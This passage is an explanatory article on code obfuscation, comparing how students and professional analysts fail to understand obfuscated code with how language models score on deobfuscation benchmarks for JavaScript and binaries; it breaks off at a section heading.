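# Can language models see through obfuscated code, and do they fail where human analysts fail?

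## What code obfuscation is and what it means to see through it

Code obfuscation rewrites a computer program so that it is harder to understand but behaves the same. Deobfuscation turns obfuscated code back into readable code with the same behaviour. For decades, human analysts did this with specialised tools. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text and code to produce text in reply to text, now do some of it too. It is less clear how well they do it and whether they fail where human analysts fail.

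Source code is the text that a programmer writes. A binary is a compiled program that a processor can run, and an analyst usually gets it without the source code. A decompiler is a tool that turns a binary into pseudocode, which is readable but approximate code, mostly without the original names. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a decompiler, a debugger (which pauses a running program for inspection) or a shell (which runs typed commands).

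### Why people obfuscate code

One reason to obfuscate code is to protect products. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997), a technical report that set much of the field's vocabulary, imagines a small developer, Alice, and a rival, Bob, who wants the algorithms inside her program. Alice writes in Java, and Java programs ship in a form that keeps nearly all the information in the source and is easy to decompile. She could sue, but a small firm may not be able to afford a legal fight with a big one, so she obfuscates her code instead. The report acknowledges that Bob will always succeed with enough time and determination, and that Alice can only increase the time and effort he needs. Copying of this sort does happen. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that apps modified and redistributed by someone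 else make up 13% of some third-party app markets.

Attackers obfuscate for a different reason, which is to get files past defences by making them hard to discover or analyse, according to *Obfuscated Files or Information* by MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques. *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign that infected 269,552 web pages in a month with scripts written largely in six punctuation characters.

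Many of the techniques are the same in both cases, and some renaming isn't meant to hide anything. Android developers, for example, routinely use a build tool that shortens names to make apps smaller. An analyst can therefore infer little about the author's intent from the fact that a file is unreadable.

### What "the same behaviour" means

The usual definition of obfuscation allows the rewritten program, P′, to differ from the original, P, in several ways. If P finishes normally, P′ must also finish and give the same output, but if P crashes or runs forever, P′ may finish or not. P′ may be slower and use more memory. It may even create files or send messages over the internet that P did not, provided the user never notices, because Collberg and colleagues define observable behaviour as "behavior as experienced by the user". This definition is good enough for Alice, but it would not suit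 somebody hunting malware, who is looking for programs that do things like secretly send messages.

To check that obfuscation hasn't changed what a program does, experimenters tend to run the original and obfuscated versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) checked their material this way in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, a study of how well students read obfuscated functions. The test can't detect differences on inputs that weren't tried.

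### The main families

Renaming is the simplest form of obfuscation. Neutral renaming replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones, such as `a` or `var1`. Misleading renaming uses plausible names that suggest the wrong purpose, but researchers use the term for slightly different methods. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that adds numbers up but is named `compute_max`. Nguyen and colleagues drew their replacements at random from other people's code, keeping to one subject area per function, so that `fibfib`, which computes a relative of the Fibonacci numbers, became `smoothArea`. A reader might well react differently to `smoothArea`, which hardly describes anything, than to `compute_max`, which describes the code wrongly.

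The text inside a program, such as messages, web addresses and commands, reveals a lot about what the program does, so obfuscators encode these strings and add a routine that decodes them when the program runs. They also insert dead code, meaning instructions that never run or whose results are never used. A reader who doesn't know the code is dead has to study it too.

An opaque predicate is a condition that always has the same result, though this is hard to see by reading the code. One example in the 1997 report tests whether x²(x+1)² is divisible by 4. It always is, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even, and the square of an even number is a multiple of 4. Whoever obfuscates the code knows this in advance, but the reader has to work it out. Opaque predicates often guard dead code, making it look as if it might run.

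Control-flow flattening hides the order of a program's steps by cutting the program into blocks and using a dispatcher to select which block runs next. The dispatcher is typically a loop around a variable that holds the next block's number. Obfuscators can layer flattening with other techniques. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) covers opaque predicates and flattening separately, and then one embedded in the other.

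Arithmetic rewriting replaces a simple calculation with a longer one. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (Feng and Saha, 2025) gives the example of rewriting `a + 1` as `(a * 4 + 4) / 4`. But in C, where an ordinary integer usually has 32 bits, the multiplication overflows once `a` passes about 537 million, and the two expressions are then no longer guaranteed to agree. A tougher variety, mixed Boolean-arithmetic, combines ordinary arithmetic with logical operations on individual bits.

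Packing compresses or encrypts a whole binary, which then unpacks itself in memory when run. MITRE notes that this also changes the file's signature, which simple virus scanners use to recognise known malware. Packing hides almost all of the program's code until someone unpacks it, while the other families of obfuscation leave the code visible but hard to read.

### One function, four ways

The harmless Python function below counts the even numbers in a list. The expression `n % 2` is the remainder after dividing `n` by two, which is 0 for even numbers.

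```python
def count_even(numbers):
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0: count += 1
    return count
```

With neutral names, the structure stays and the hints go:

```python
def f(a):
    b = 0
    for c in a:
        if c % 2 == 0: b += 1
    return b
```

With one misleading name, everything is as it was except the first line:

```python
def count_odd(numbers):
    count = 0
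    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0: count += 1
    return count
```

And flattened, with the original names left in place:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    state, i, count = 0, 0, 0
    while state != 4:
        if state == 0:
            state = 1 if i < len(numbers) else 4
        elif state == 1:
            state = 2 if numbers[i] % 2 == 0 else 3
        elif state == 2:
            count += 1
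            state = 3
        elif state == 3:
            i += 1
            state = 0
    return count
```

For the input [3, 4, 6], the original starts `count` at 0 and loops three times. `count` stays at 0 after 3, which is odd, then increases to 1 after 4 and to 2 after 6, because both are even. The function returns 2.

The flattened version needs twelve passes through its loop. The variable `i` marks the position in the list, and positions start from 0.

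| Pass | Block | What happens | `i` after | `count` after | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A number remains | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 is odd | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Move along the list | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | A number remains | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 is even | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | Add one | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | Move along the list | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | A number remains | 2 | 1 | 1 |
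| 9 | 1 | 6 is even | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | Add one | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 3 | Move along the list | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | No number remains | 3 | 2 | 4 (stop) |

It also returns 2. The two versions return the same result for any list of whole numbers. But if the input is a set, a Python collection whose items have no positions, the original still counts the even numbers while the flattened version stops with an error. Tests that use only lists would miss this difference.

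Collberg and colleagues proposed a measure called potency for how much harder a rewriting makes a program to understand. If E is some measure of complexity, P is the original program and P′ is the rewritten one, potency is E(P′)/E(P) − 1, so zero means no harder than before. One of their complexity measures increases with the number of decisions in the code. The original function has two decisions (does a number remain, and is it even) and the flattened one has seven, which gives a potency of 7/2 − 1 = 2.5. The renamed versions score zero. None of the seven measures on the 1997 list takes account of what a name means, even though Collberg and colleagues say in the same report that scrambled names are much more confusing than lost formatting.

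Potency is how much an obfuscation confuses human readers, while resilience is how much trouble it gives an automatic deobfuscator. Adding a pointless test such as `if (5==2)` raises a program's complexity score, but its resilience is low because a simple tool can delete it. Scrambling names is extremely resilient because it removes the original names from the program, and no tool can recover them with certainty. Language models are hard to place in this scheme because they are automatic tools, but names and familiar patterns affect their answers, as they do with human readers.

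### Four tasks that go by one name

"Seeing through" obfuscated code can mean at least four things, and studies that sound alike often test different ones.

Output prediction means giving the exact output of a program on a given input without running it. Given [3, 4, 6], the functions above output 2. Nguyen and colleagues chose this task because it has a single right answer, unlike a summary. It is also narrow, since a patient reader could go through all twelve passes, get 2, and never notice that the function counts even numbers.

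Stating purpose means saying what the code does, for example "it counts the even numbers in a list". Someone has to grade these answers, and Le and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate each summary on five scales. A descriptive name can also reveal the answer, since a reader who sees `count_even` at the top of the code doesn't need to read the rest.

Restoring readable code is more demanding, because the result must be readable and also behave the same. Feng and Saha warn that models sometimes produce code that compiles but behaves differently. This is hard to check for binaries, since pseudocode generally does not run. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), a benchmark for this task, therefore uses four separate scores: overlap in wording with the unobfuscated pseudocode, preservation of meaning, simplicity, and readability. It estimates preservation of meaning from similarity, without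 running tests.

The remaining task is to judge whether code is malicious. Recall is the share of malicious files that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious. A judge who flags everything has perfect recall, and one who flags whatever looks obfuscated may also score well on some collections of files without understanding any of them.

Success at one of these does not imply success at another, even within a single task. For example, detecting that a name has been replaced is a different skill from recovering the original. Queyrut and colleagues tested three language models on obfuscated Java code from 51 projects. The best result for detecting which names an obfuscator had replaced was 91.56% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The best overall result for recovering the exact original name was 16.42%. This second figure understates how useful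 the restored names were, because exact matching counted one model's `getResource` as a miss when the original was `getURL`.

A model can correctly state what code does and still restore it badly. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) planted wrong names in a small physics simulation and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 restore it. In 15 of the 17 scored runs where a wrong name survived, the model's comments still described the operation correctly, for instance a repelling force under the name "attraction". The exact rate means little, because the runs all concern one program and he scored them alone, knowing which names were wrong.

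### Three ways in which failures can be alike

The claim that models fail "like people" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that models and people find the same code difficult, miss the same things, or fail for the same reasons, and each of these needs its own evidence.

Shared difficulty means that people and models find the same pieces of code hard. To measure it, researchers give both groups the same pieces, calculate the share of each group that got each piece right, and compare the two orderings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) do this for output prediction. They rightly keep the result separate from accuracy, because a model that fails on most pieces can still fail most often on the ones that people find hardest.

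Shared misses means that two auditors fail on the same individual items, so that one does not catch what the other lets through. Group averages cannot settle this. If half the people and half the runs of a model fail on some function, a particular person and a particular run may fail on it together or not. The measurement needs both sets of answers item by item, plus a correction for chance, because two auditors who each make mistakes will sometimes coincide by luck. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, worked out such a measure for people and image-recognition systems. If the two are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their mistakes are unrelated, they should be both right or both wrong on a share

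c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the items. With c_obs as the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose a person and a model each look at the same 100 malicious functions and each catch 80. If their misses are unrelated, they should both catch about 64 and both miss about 4, so c_exp is 0.68. Now suppose they both miss 12. Then they both catch 72, so c_obs is 0.84 and κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. Each auditor still catches 80, but 12 malicious functions get past the pair instead of 4. Anyone who combines auditors therefore has to know how much their errors overlap as well as their error rates. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) works with both quantities.

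Shared cause means that people and models fail for the same reason, such as trusting a misleading name. Matching errors are not enough to show this, because different methods can produce the same output, as Geirhos and colleagues illustrate with Quicksort and Mergesort. They also argue that a κ of zero rules out a shared strategy. That seems a little strong for work done with pencil and paper, because two people could trace code by the same method and still make mistakes in different places.

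Showing that people and models fail for the same reason requires an experiment that tests both and changes only the suspected cause in the program. The misleading version above would work for this. On [3, 4, 6], a reader who traces the code answers 2, and a reader who trusts the name `count_odd` answers 1. If both people and models switched from 2 to 1 when only that name changed, the name would be the likely cause in both. If their wrong answers were instead scattered over other numbers, the name might have distracted them in quite different ways.

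## How human analysts fail on obfuscated code

Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment similar to this one on people. They gave 50 computer science undergraduates short functions, some with misleading names, and asked for the exact output. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen have since given the same tasks to language models.

### Fifty students with pencil and paper

The functions came from a public collection of programming exercises, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript, all under 15 lines long. Nguyen and colleagues made four obfuscated versions of each: one with neutral names, one with misleading names, one with altered control flow (flattening and similar changes), and one with both neutral names and altered control flow. The students sat in one room for 75 minutes and could not run any code. Each answered 12 questions and never saw the same function twice, which gave 600 answers.

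The researchers replaced the function's own name with a placeholder such as `myFunct` in every version except the misleading one, so even the original version lacked that clue.

| Version | JavaScript | Python | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.3% (29 of 67) | 37.5% (24 of 64) | 40.5% |
| Neutral names | 21.3% (10 of 47) | 52.5% (31 of 59) | 38.7% |
| Misleading names | 26.2% (16 of 61) | 50.0% (30 of 60) | 38.0% |
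| Altered control flow | 25.8% (16 of 62) | 42.6% (26 of 61) | 34.1% |
| Neutral names and altered control flow | 15.9% (10 of 63) | 48.2% (27 of 56) | 31.1% |

The last column is weaker evidence of a steady decline than it appears. Nguyen and colleagues give no significance test for the drop from 40.5% to 31.1%. If all the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

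The drop in JavaScript, from 43.3% to 15.9%, is much harder to attribute to chance. By the same rough calculation, a drop that large would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. The true probability is somewhat higher because answers from the same student, or about the same function, are not independent.

In Python, by contrast, students did better on every obfuscated version than on the original, and best with neutral names. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original names led students to make assumptions, and that without those names they had to look at the code. For example, in one function that returns a list, some students got the words right but forgot that the result was a list. This mistake was less common with neutral names than with the original ones.

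This may be true of that function, but a difference of about nine answers is weak evidence for it. The study also can't show that the two languages differ, because the researchers selected the Python and JavaScript functions separately and obfuscated them with different tools, and only about six students saw each version of a function. In JavaScript, altering the control flow also turned ordinary numbers into hexadecimal, which some students clearly could not read. A few answered "0x0" or "0x1", and others wrote that they didn't know.

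Misleading names hurt students about as much as neutral names did (38.0% against 38.7% overall), and in JavaScript the misleading version was slightly easier. If people simply believed the names they read, misleading names should have been clearly worse than neutral ones. But the misleading names were chosen at random, like `smoothArea`, and a plainly false name like `count_odd` might do more harm.

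The students also got most of the original functions wrong, which left limited room for obfuscation to lower their accuracy. None was a professional analyst, 16 of the 50 had never used JavaScript, and 14 had never used Python. In Python, accuracy rose from 32% among students with no experience of the language to about 51% among those with up to a year, but in JavaScript experience made no significant difference.

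### Haste, and what it proves

Students spent an average of 140 seconds on each question about original code and about a minute longer on each one about obfuscated code. At that rate, 12 questions take roughly 40 minutes, so the typical student had plenty of time left. Yet many wrong answers came within 50 seconds, which is hardly enough time to trace a loop by hand.

One example is the function `fibfib`, which returns 927 for the input 14. Each number in its sequence is the sum of the three before it. Nguyen and colleagues collected twelve answers to the versions with original or misleading names, and one was right. Most of the others were close to the input, such as 12 or 15, or were small Fibonacci numbers, such as 3 or 5. These answers are too small to have come from carrying the sum through fourteen steps.

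Nguyen and colleagues explain their results with dual-process theory from psychology, which separates quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. On this view, programmers usually answer quickly by recognising familiar names and patterns. Obfuscation removes those cues or makes them false, so the reader has to trace the code step by step. The researchers compare this to the Stroop effect, where people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. The extra minute would then be the time it takes to suppress the first, intuitive answer.

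Some of the data fit this well. Fast answers were less accurate than slow ones on obfuscated code. The gap was widest for altered control flow, at 15.1 percentage points, and slow answers were most accurate on code with misleading names. On most of the other versions, students who were right tended to be faster than those who were wrong, presumably because they read code fluently. With misleading names, the students who were right were slower in both languages, as one would expect if hasty readers believed the names and careful readers checked them.

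Slow answers were more accurate overall, even though correct answers were usually quicker within a single version. The mix of languages probably explains part of this, because students took longer over Python and also got more of it right, so the slow answers in a pooled sample include more Python. The result for misleading names is more convincing because it doesn't depend on pooling.

Slower answers were more accurate, but only up to a point. In Python with altered control flow, accuracy was 20% among the very fast answers, 64% among the slow ones and 33% among the very slow ones. Each group averaged only about a dozen answers, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the three longest attempts in the study, which lasted up to 20 minutes, were also all wrong.

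I would separate the pattern from the theory here, as the data support the first much better than the second.

Response time doesn't show how somebody was thinking, since a quick wrong answer may come from a false intuition, from not knowing the language or from not caring much. Neutral names also added about as much time as misleading ones, although a name like `var_bc5a` suggests no answer that a reader would have to suppress. A random name like `smoothArea` doesn't point to any particular wrong output, so nobody can tell from a student's mistake whether the name caused it. Removing names hurt in JavaScript and helped in Python, which the theory can explain only by assuming that names were useful in one language and harmful in the other. Nobody tested that assumption separately.

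### Larger programs, with tools

*A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency of source code obfuscation* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) came closer to analysts' usual working conditions than tests that use 15-line functions and a pencil. In five experiments, 74 students at four universities attacked a car-racing game and a chat program, each 1,000 to 1,200 lines of Java before obfuscation. They worked from decompiled code, with an editor and a debugger, and could run the programs. Two tasks tested understanding, such as finding the code that counts laps. The other two required changing the program, such as making sure the car never runs out of fuel.

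Two of the experiments compared clear code with code whose names had been replaced by neutral ones. Students made 48 of 56 changes correctly on the clear code and 32 of 60 on the renamed code. On the understanding tasks, they were right about equally often on both, but correct answers took roughly two and a half times as long on the renamed code. Even the best students slowed down. In one experiment, the quickest correct answer to a question about the chat program's message format took one minute on clear code and 25 minutes on renamed code.

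Opaque predicates hindered the students much less, even though they made the programs more than three times as long. Students made 22 of 28 changes correctly with them and 21 of 32 without. Correct changes took longer with the predicates, 8.6 minutes on average instead of 5.6. One likely reason for the small effect is that the students could run the code, and someone who follows a program in a debugger never enters the false branches.

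This seems to conflict with the pencil-and-paper study, where altered control flow hurt performance more overall than renaming did. The difference in tasks could explain this. In a thousand-line program, an analyst first has to find the relevant code, and names help with that. A 15-line function requires no search, so the analyst only has to follow the steps, which altered control flow makes harder. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies also altered control flow in different ways.

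*Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs Protected with Obfuscation* (Regano, Canavese and colleagues, 2025) tested flattening on a larger group. The researchers planted a bug in each of three small C programs and gave 152 master's students 70 minutes to find and fix it in each of two obfuscated programs. In the noughts-and-crosses game, for example, a winning move by the player changed the board so that the computer won. The researchers used two kinds of flattening, separately and together. One of them used opaque predicates to hide how the dispatcher chose the next block.

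With the simpler kind of flattening alone, between 64% and 88% of students succeeded, depending on the program. With both kinds, between 33% and 62% did, and the odds of success were less than a fifth as high. Students who succeeded with both kinds needed only about six minutes more. The number of lines in the obfuscated program predicted success almost exactly as well as the program and type of obfuscation together. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from length, though with three programs it is hard to separate length from everything else that changed with it.

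The students in this experiment knew there was a bug, could see its effect by running the program, and had the source code. An auditor checking unfamiliar code for hidden behaviour may have none of these advantages.

Hiding data slows people down too. In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2017) merged several variables into one, so that the code had to extract each value with bitwise operations. Fifteen students attacked two small lottery programs. On the easier one, obfuscation raised the average time from 6.5 minutes to 56. Across both programs, successes fell from 9 of 13 attempts to 6 of 14, though in such a small group the drop could well be chance. With the obfuscated code, the students also used the debugger more and spent more of their time running the program.

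In these experiments with tools, analysts often failed by not finishing in time. Regano and colleagues note that most failed attempts lasted until the time was up, and Viticchié and colleagues could not tell students who ran out of time from those who would never have succeeded. An analyst who runs out of time usually knows that the job isn't done and can say so, whereas one who gives a quick wrong answer, like the confident "15" for `fibfib`, may not know that anything is wrong.

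### Professionals at work

There is much less evidence about professionals, and most of it describes how they work rather than counting their mistakes. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) studied three reports by professional security testers who had attacked protected commercial software. The programs ranged from about 6,500 to 338,000 lines. Seven researchers annotated the reports independently, then agreed on a description of what the testers did.

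The testers read as little obfuscated code as they could. They used clues such as text strings, calls to the operating system and recognisable libraries to narrow the search to a small part of the program. They formed a hypothesis about how the protection worked, tested it by running or analysing the code, and revised their plan if the result surprised them. They kept estimating how much effort each route would take and chose the easiest. Undoing an obfuscation often took too much effort, so they preferred to get past the protection by changing the program's behaviour while it ran.

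Such a tester might fix on an early hypothesis and miss evidence against it, but we can't tell from the reports how often that happens. The testers wrote them afterwards, in their own words, and nobody compared their hypotheses at each stage with the truth. If anything, the testers describe changing their minds when an attack failed. But a failed attack is useful feedback, and an auditor who wrongly concludes that a program is harmless gets no such feedback.

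*Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) reports from interviews that experienced reverse engineers also have trouble managing their hypotheses and organising their results. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2020), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues asked 16 reverse engineers to describe how they had analysed a program, including the hypotheses they formed. Both studies rely on what people remember and choose to tell, so they can show what analysts find difficult but not how many errors those difficulties cause.

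In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) logged which blocks of instructions people read in a binary and for how long. They built a website that looked like a professional tool for reading binaries but blurred everything except the block under the mouse pointer. The 72 participants, 33 experts and 39 novices, spent 272 hours on two small programs. The programs had lost their original names but were not otherwise obfuscated.

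Experts were 3.7 times faster on average, partly because Mantovani and colleagues counted people as experts only if they finished within 172 minutes. The differences in how the two groups read the code are more informative. The two programs had 155 blocks in total, of which 94 mattered for the solution. The median expert never opened 24 of the 155 blocks, while the median novice skipped only 6. Experts also dismissed about 22% of blocks after a single look of under two seconds, compared with 7% for novices.

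Novices kept going back to blocks they had already seen, making 4,326 block visits on average, compared with 1,368 for experts. In both groups, people who returned to code more often took longer to finish. This fits the idea that readers lose track of what they have worked out and have to reread the code. The blurring probably made this worse, since nobody could glance at a neighbouring block to check a value.

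Skipping code is efficient when the skipped parts are irrelevant, but it could be a weakness when somebody has hidden a harmful step in a part that looks dull. The experiment doesn't show how often experts would miss such a step, because neither program contained one and the analysis covers only people who solved both tasks. Another 23 people responded to the invitation but did not complete the tests, and their mistakes might have been the most useful to study.

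### The blind spots and the evidence for them

These experiments support some common beliefs about human weaknesses much better than others.

- Dependence on good names has the firmest support. Taking names away made students slower and less successful on realistic Java programs in two separate experiments, with 32 students between them. The Python results of Nguyen and colleagues are an exception.
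- Trust in wrong names has weak support. Misleading names did no more harm than neutral ones, and the main sign of trust is that correct answers took longer than wrong ones. No experiment here traced a particular mistake to a particular name.
- Answering in haste has moderate support as a pattern, from one study of students. Nobody assigned students at random to answer quickly or slowly, so haste may be a symptom of not understanding the code and not the cause of the mistake.
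- Losing track of state, meaning the current values and position in a program, has moderate but indirect support. People fail more often when there is more code to follow, and they reread a great deal. The researchers did not record the step at which a reader's account of the program went wrong.
- Fixing on an early hypothesis has almost no direct support in work on obfuscated code. Professionals rely on hypotheses and find them hard to manage, but none of these studies measured how often they hold on to a wrong one.

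## Benchmarks of models restoring obfuscated code

Researchers often ask language models to write a clean copy of obfuscated code, because a model can restore thousands of programs and a script can score the results. The people in the human studies had only to understand the code or change what it did. Whether a model needs a clean copy before it can use the code is a separate question. The benchmarks contain far more data than the human studies, but their scores are harder to interpret because a bad restoration can do well on almost any single measure.

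### How researchers score a restoration

In a restoration benchmark, researchers run clean programs through an obfuscator, give the obfuscated copies to a model, and compare the model's restorations with the originals.

The most direct way to compare restored code with the original is to run both on the same inputs, but this doesn't measure whether the code became easier to read. A tool that returned the obfuscated code unchanged would pass every test, because that code already behaves like the original.

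Text similarity takes less computation to measure. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that two texts share, and CodeBLEU also compares the structure of the code and the way data moves through it. Swapping `==` for `!=` reverses a condition but hardly lowers the score, so a restoration that behaves wrongly can score well. A good restoration can also score badly. *JsDeObsBench* (Chen, Jin and Lin, 2025) describes a malicious script that the model CodeLlama restored with helpful names such as `shell` and `stream`. The restored script downloaded and ran a program, just as the original did. It scored 0.09 out of 1 because the attacker had already obfuscated the original, so the readable version looked nothing like it.

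Pseudocode from a binary generally can't run, so researchers sometimes estimate similarity of meaning from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. BinDeObfBench, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, combines two parts:

score = 0.55 × E + 0.45 × J

E is the similarity of the two embeddings. J is the number of parameters, global variables, function calls and return values that both versions contain, divided by the number that either contains. In a test on pairs of known status, a matching pair would score higher than a non-matching one about 93% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare averages over hundreds of functions, but not to establish that any particular restoration is right.

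Simplicity scores usually come from Halstead's measures, which count a program's operators (such as `+`) and operands (the names and numbers they act on). Chen and colleagues define simplification as 1 − H_restored/H_obfuscated, where H is the total count. If the obfuscated version has 400 operators and operands and the restoration has 100, the score is 0.75. Deleting part of the program also raises the score, so a model that restored the flattened `count_even` as the single line `return 0` would get a very high simplicity score.

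### JavaScript: shorter code, less reliable behaviour

Chen and colleagues took 1,298 JavaScript programs, each solving a different programming-contest problem, and applied seven obfuscation techniques singly and in combination to produce 36,260 obfuscated programs. The techniques included neutral renaming, string hiding, dead-code insertion and control-flow flattening. One feature, called self-defending, makes a program malfunction if someone reformats it or renames its identifiers.

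Chen and colleagues tested five small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, all from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now dated. They gave each model one worked example before its task. For comparison, they also ran two conventional, rule-based tools. The table shows averages over the seven single techniques.

| System | Valid syntax | Same behaviour | Simplification | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
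| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 93.4% | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Codestral | 99.0% | 84.2% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 99.1% | 64.3% | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| CodeLlama | 98.7% | 60.1% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 93.5% | 43.7% | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B (labelled Mixtral) | 97.2% | 30.0% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Synchrony (conventional) | 100% | 83.5% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| JS-deobfuscator (conventional) | 100% | 84.0% | 0.02 | 0.49 |

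The best models wrote simpler code than the tools did. GPT-4o's simplification score was 1.7 times Synchrony's. JS-deobfuscator kept 84% of programs working but made them hardly any simpler, so preserved behaviour alone isn't enough to judge deobfuscation.

GPT-4o also appears to beat the tools on behaviour by about ten points, but this lead comes from one technique, self-defending code, where both tools failed and only 2 of the 1,298 programs still worked. The tools' averages on the other six techniques work out at about 97% or 98%, no worse than GPT-4o's.

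Across the six models, under 3% of restorations had invalid syntax, but 37% failed the behaviour tests. So roughly a third of all restorations were syntactically valid programs that crashed or gave wrong results.

The models did much worse when techniques were combined. With six at once, GPT-4o's restorations passed the behaviour tests about 20% of the time, and the other models' about 2%. Between one technique and all seven, GPT-4o's rate of valid syntax fell by 81 percentage points and its rate of correct behaviour by 83, so most failures were broken or missing code, which would have been easy to notice. Some failures occurred because the answers ran too long. Chen and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) per answer, enough for the longest original program, but some models kept copying out the obfuscator's lookup tables until they hit a limit. The conventional tools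 also did far worse, though every program with all seven techniques includes the self-defending feature, which defeats those tools by itself.

Longer programs were also harder for some models. As programs grew from 100–200 characters to 900–1,000, Mistral 7B's rate of correct behaviour fell by 34 points and Codestral's by only 5. Chen and colleagues attribute this to early mistakes carrying forward, because each token a model writes depends on the ones before it. That is plausible, but longer programs are probably harder in other ways too, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. A thousand characters is also only a few dozen lines, so we can't infer much from this result about programs of realistic size.

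The malicious scripts had no test inputs, so the researchers recorded what each script did while running, such as the files it wrote and the addresses it contacted. The best model on this measure, DeepSeek-Coder, preserved the recorded behaviour in 25% of cases, compared with 84% and 86% for the two tools. Mistral 7B had the best simplification score of any system, 0.64, but preserved behaviour in 3% of cases. GPT-4o refused many requests, and only a third of its answers were valid code.

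### Binaries: when doing nothing scores 72%

BinDeObfBench starts from 2,092 C and C++ programs, which are also contest solutions. Applying six obfuscation techniques in all 63 possible combinations, then compiling each result for four processor types at four optimisation levels, gives 2,108,736 obfuscated programs. The paper also gives the number of binaries as 1,564,816, without explaining the difference. The researchers tested the models on samples of 500 functions per configuration.

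*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* appeared in April 2026 but tests older models, including GPT-4o and two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also trained a small model for deobfuscation, following an earlier system called ChatDEOB. The small model's training examples did not overlap with the test but came from the same collection of programs.

The next table gives the combined score for meaning, in percent. The "untouched" column shows the score of the obfuscated pseudocode without any restoration.

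| Technique | Untouched | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | GPT-4o | ChatDEOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction substitution | 86.2 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| Mixed Boolean-arithmetic | 73.7 | 74.7 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 75.3 |
| Bogus control flow (fake branches) | 71.0 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 68.1 | 72.5 |
| Opaque predicates | 70.0 | 63.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 80.1 |
| Flattening | 68.2 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 78.2 | 74.0 |
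| Split-up assignments | 60.8 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 85.0 |
| Average | 71.7 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 78.2 |

DeepSeek-R1's score of 81.6% on instruction substitution is high, but the untouched obfuscated code scored higher (first column), so the model's restoration was further from the original than the code it was given. DeepSeek-R1 scored below the untouched code on four of the six techniques, and o1 did so on all six.

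This could mean that the models damaged the programs, or that they rewrote them well but lost points because their style differed from a decompiler's. Both probably happened, but nobody can say in what proportion without code that runs. There is some evidence that text overlap depends on style as well as meaning. With five worked examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's text overlap with the original rose from 48% to 66%, while its score for meaning rose only from 69.7% to 70.3%. The examples seem mainly to have taught it the expected style.

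Stacking obfuscation techniques reversed the order of the models. With one technique, the specially trained model averaged 78.2% and DeepSeek-R1 69.7%. With all six, the trained model fell to 58.3% and DeepSeek-R1 to 62.9%. The researchers conclude that reasoning ability matters more than specialised training once obfuscation becomes heavy. The comparison partly supports this, but it involves very few models. The 62.9% is also an average similarity score, not the share of programs DeepSeek-R1 restored or of behaviour it preserved. On the same scale, code obfuscated with one technique scores 71.7% before any model tries to restore it.

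The advantage of reasoning is also less clear on flattening. The paper names DeepSeek-R1 as the best model there, but GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, scored higher on meaning. D810, a conventional tool, did far better than either on text overlap, with 83% against 46% for DeepSeek-R1 and 27% for GPT-4o. D810 works only on patterns its rules cover, and the researchers left it out of the tests on combined techniques because it couldn't process them.

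### Helping the model with steps or with facts

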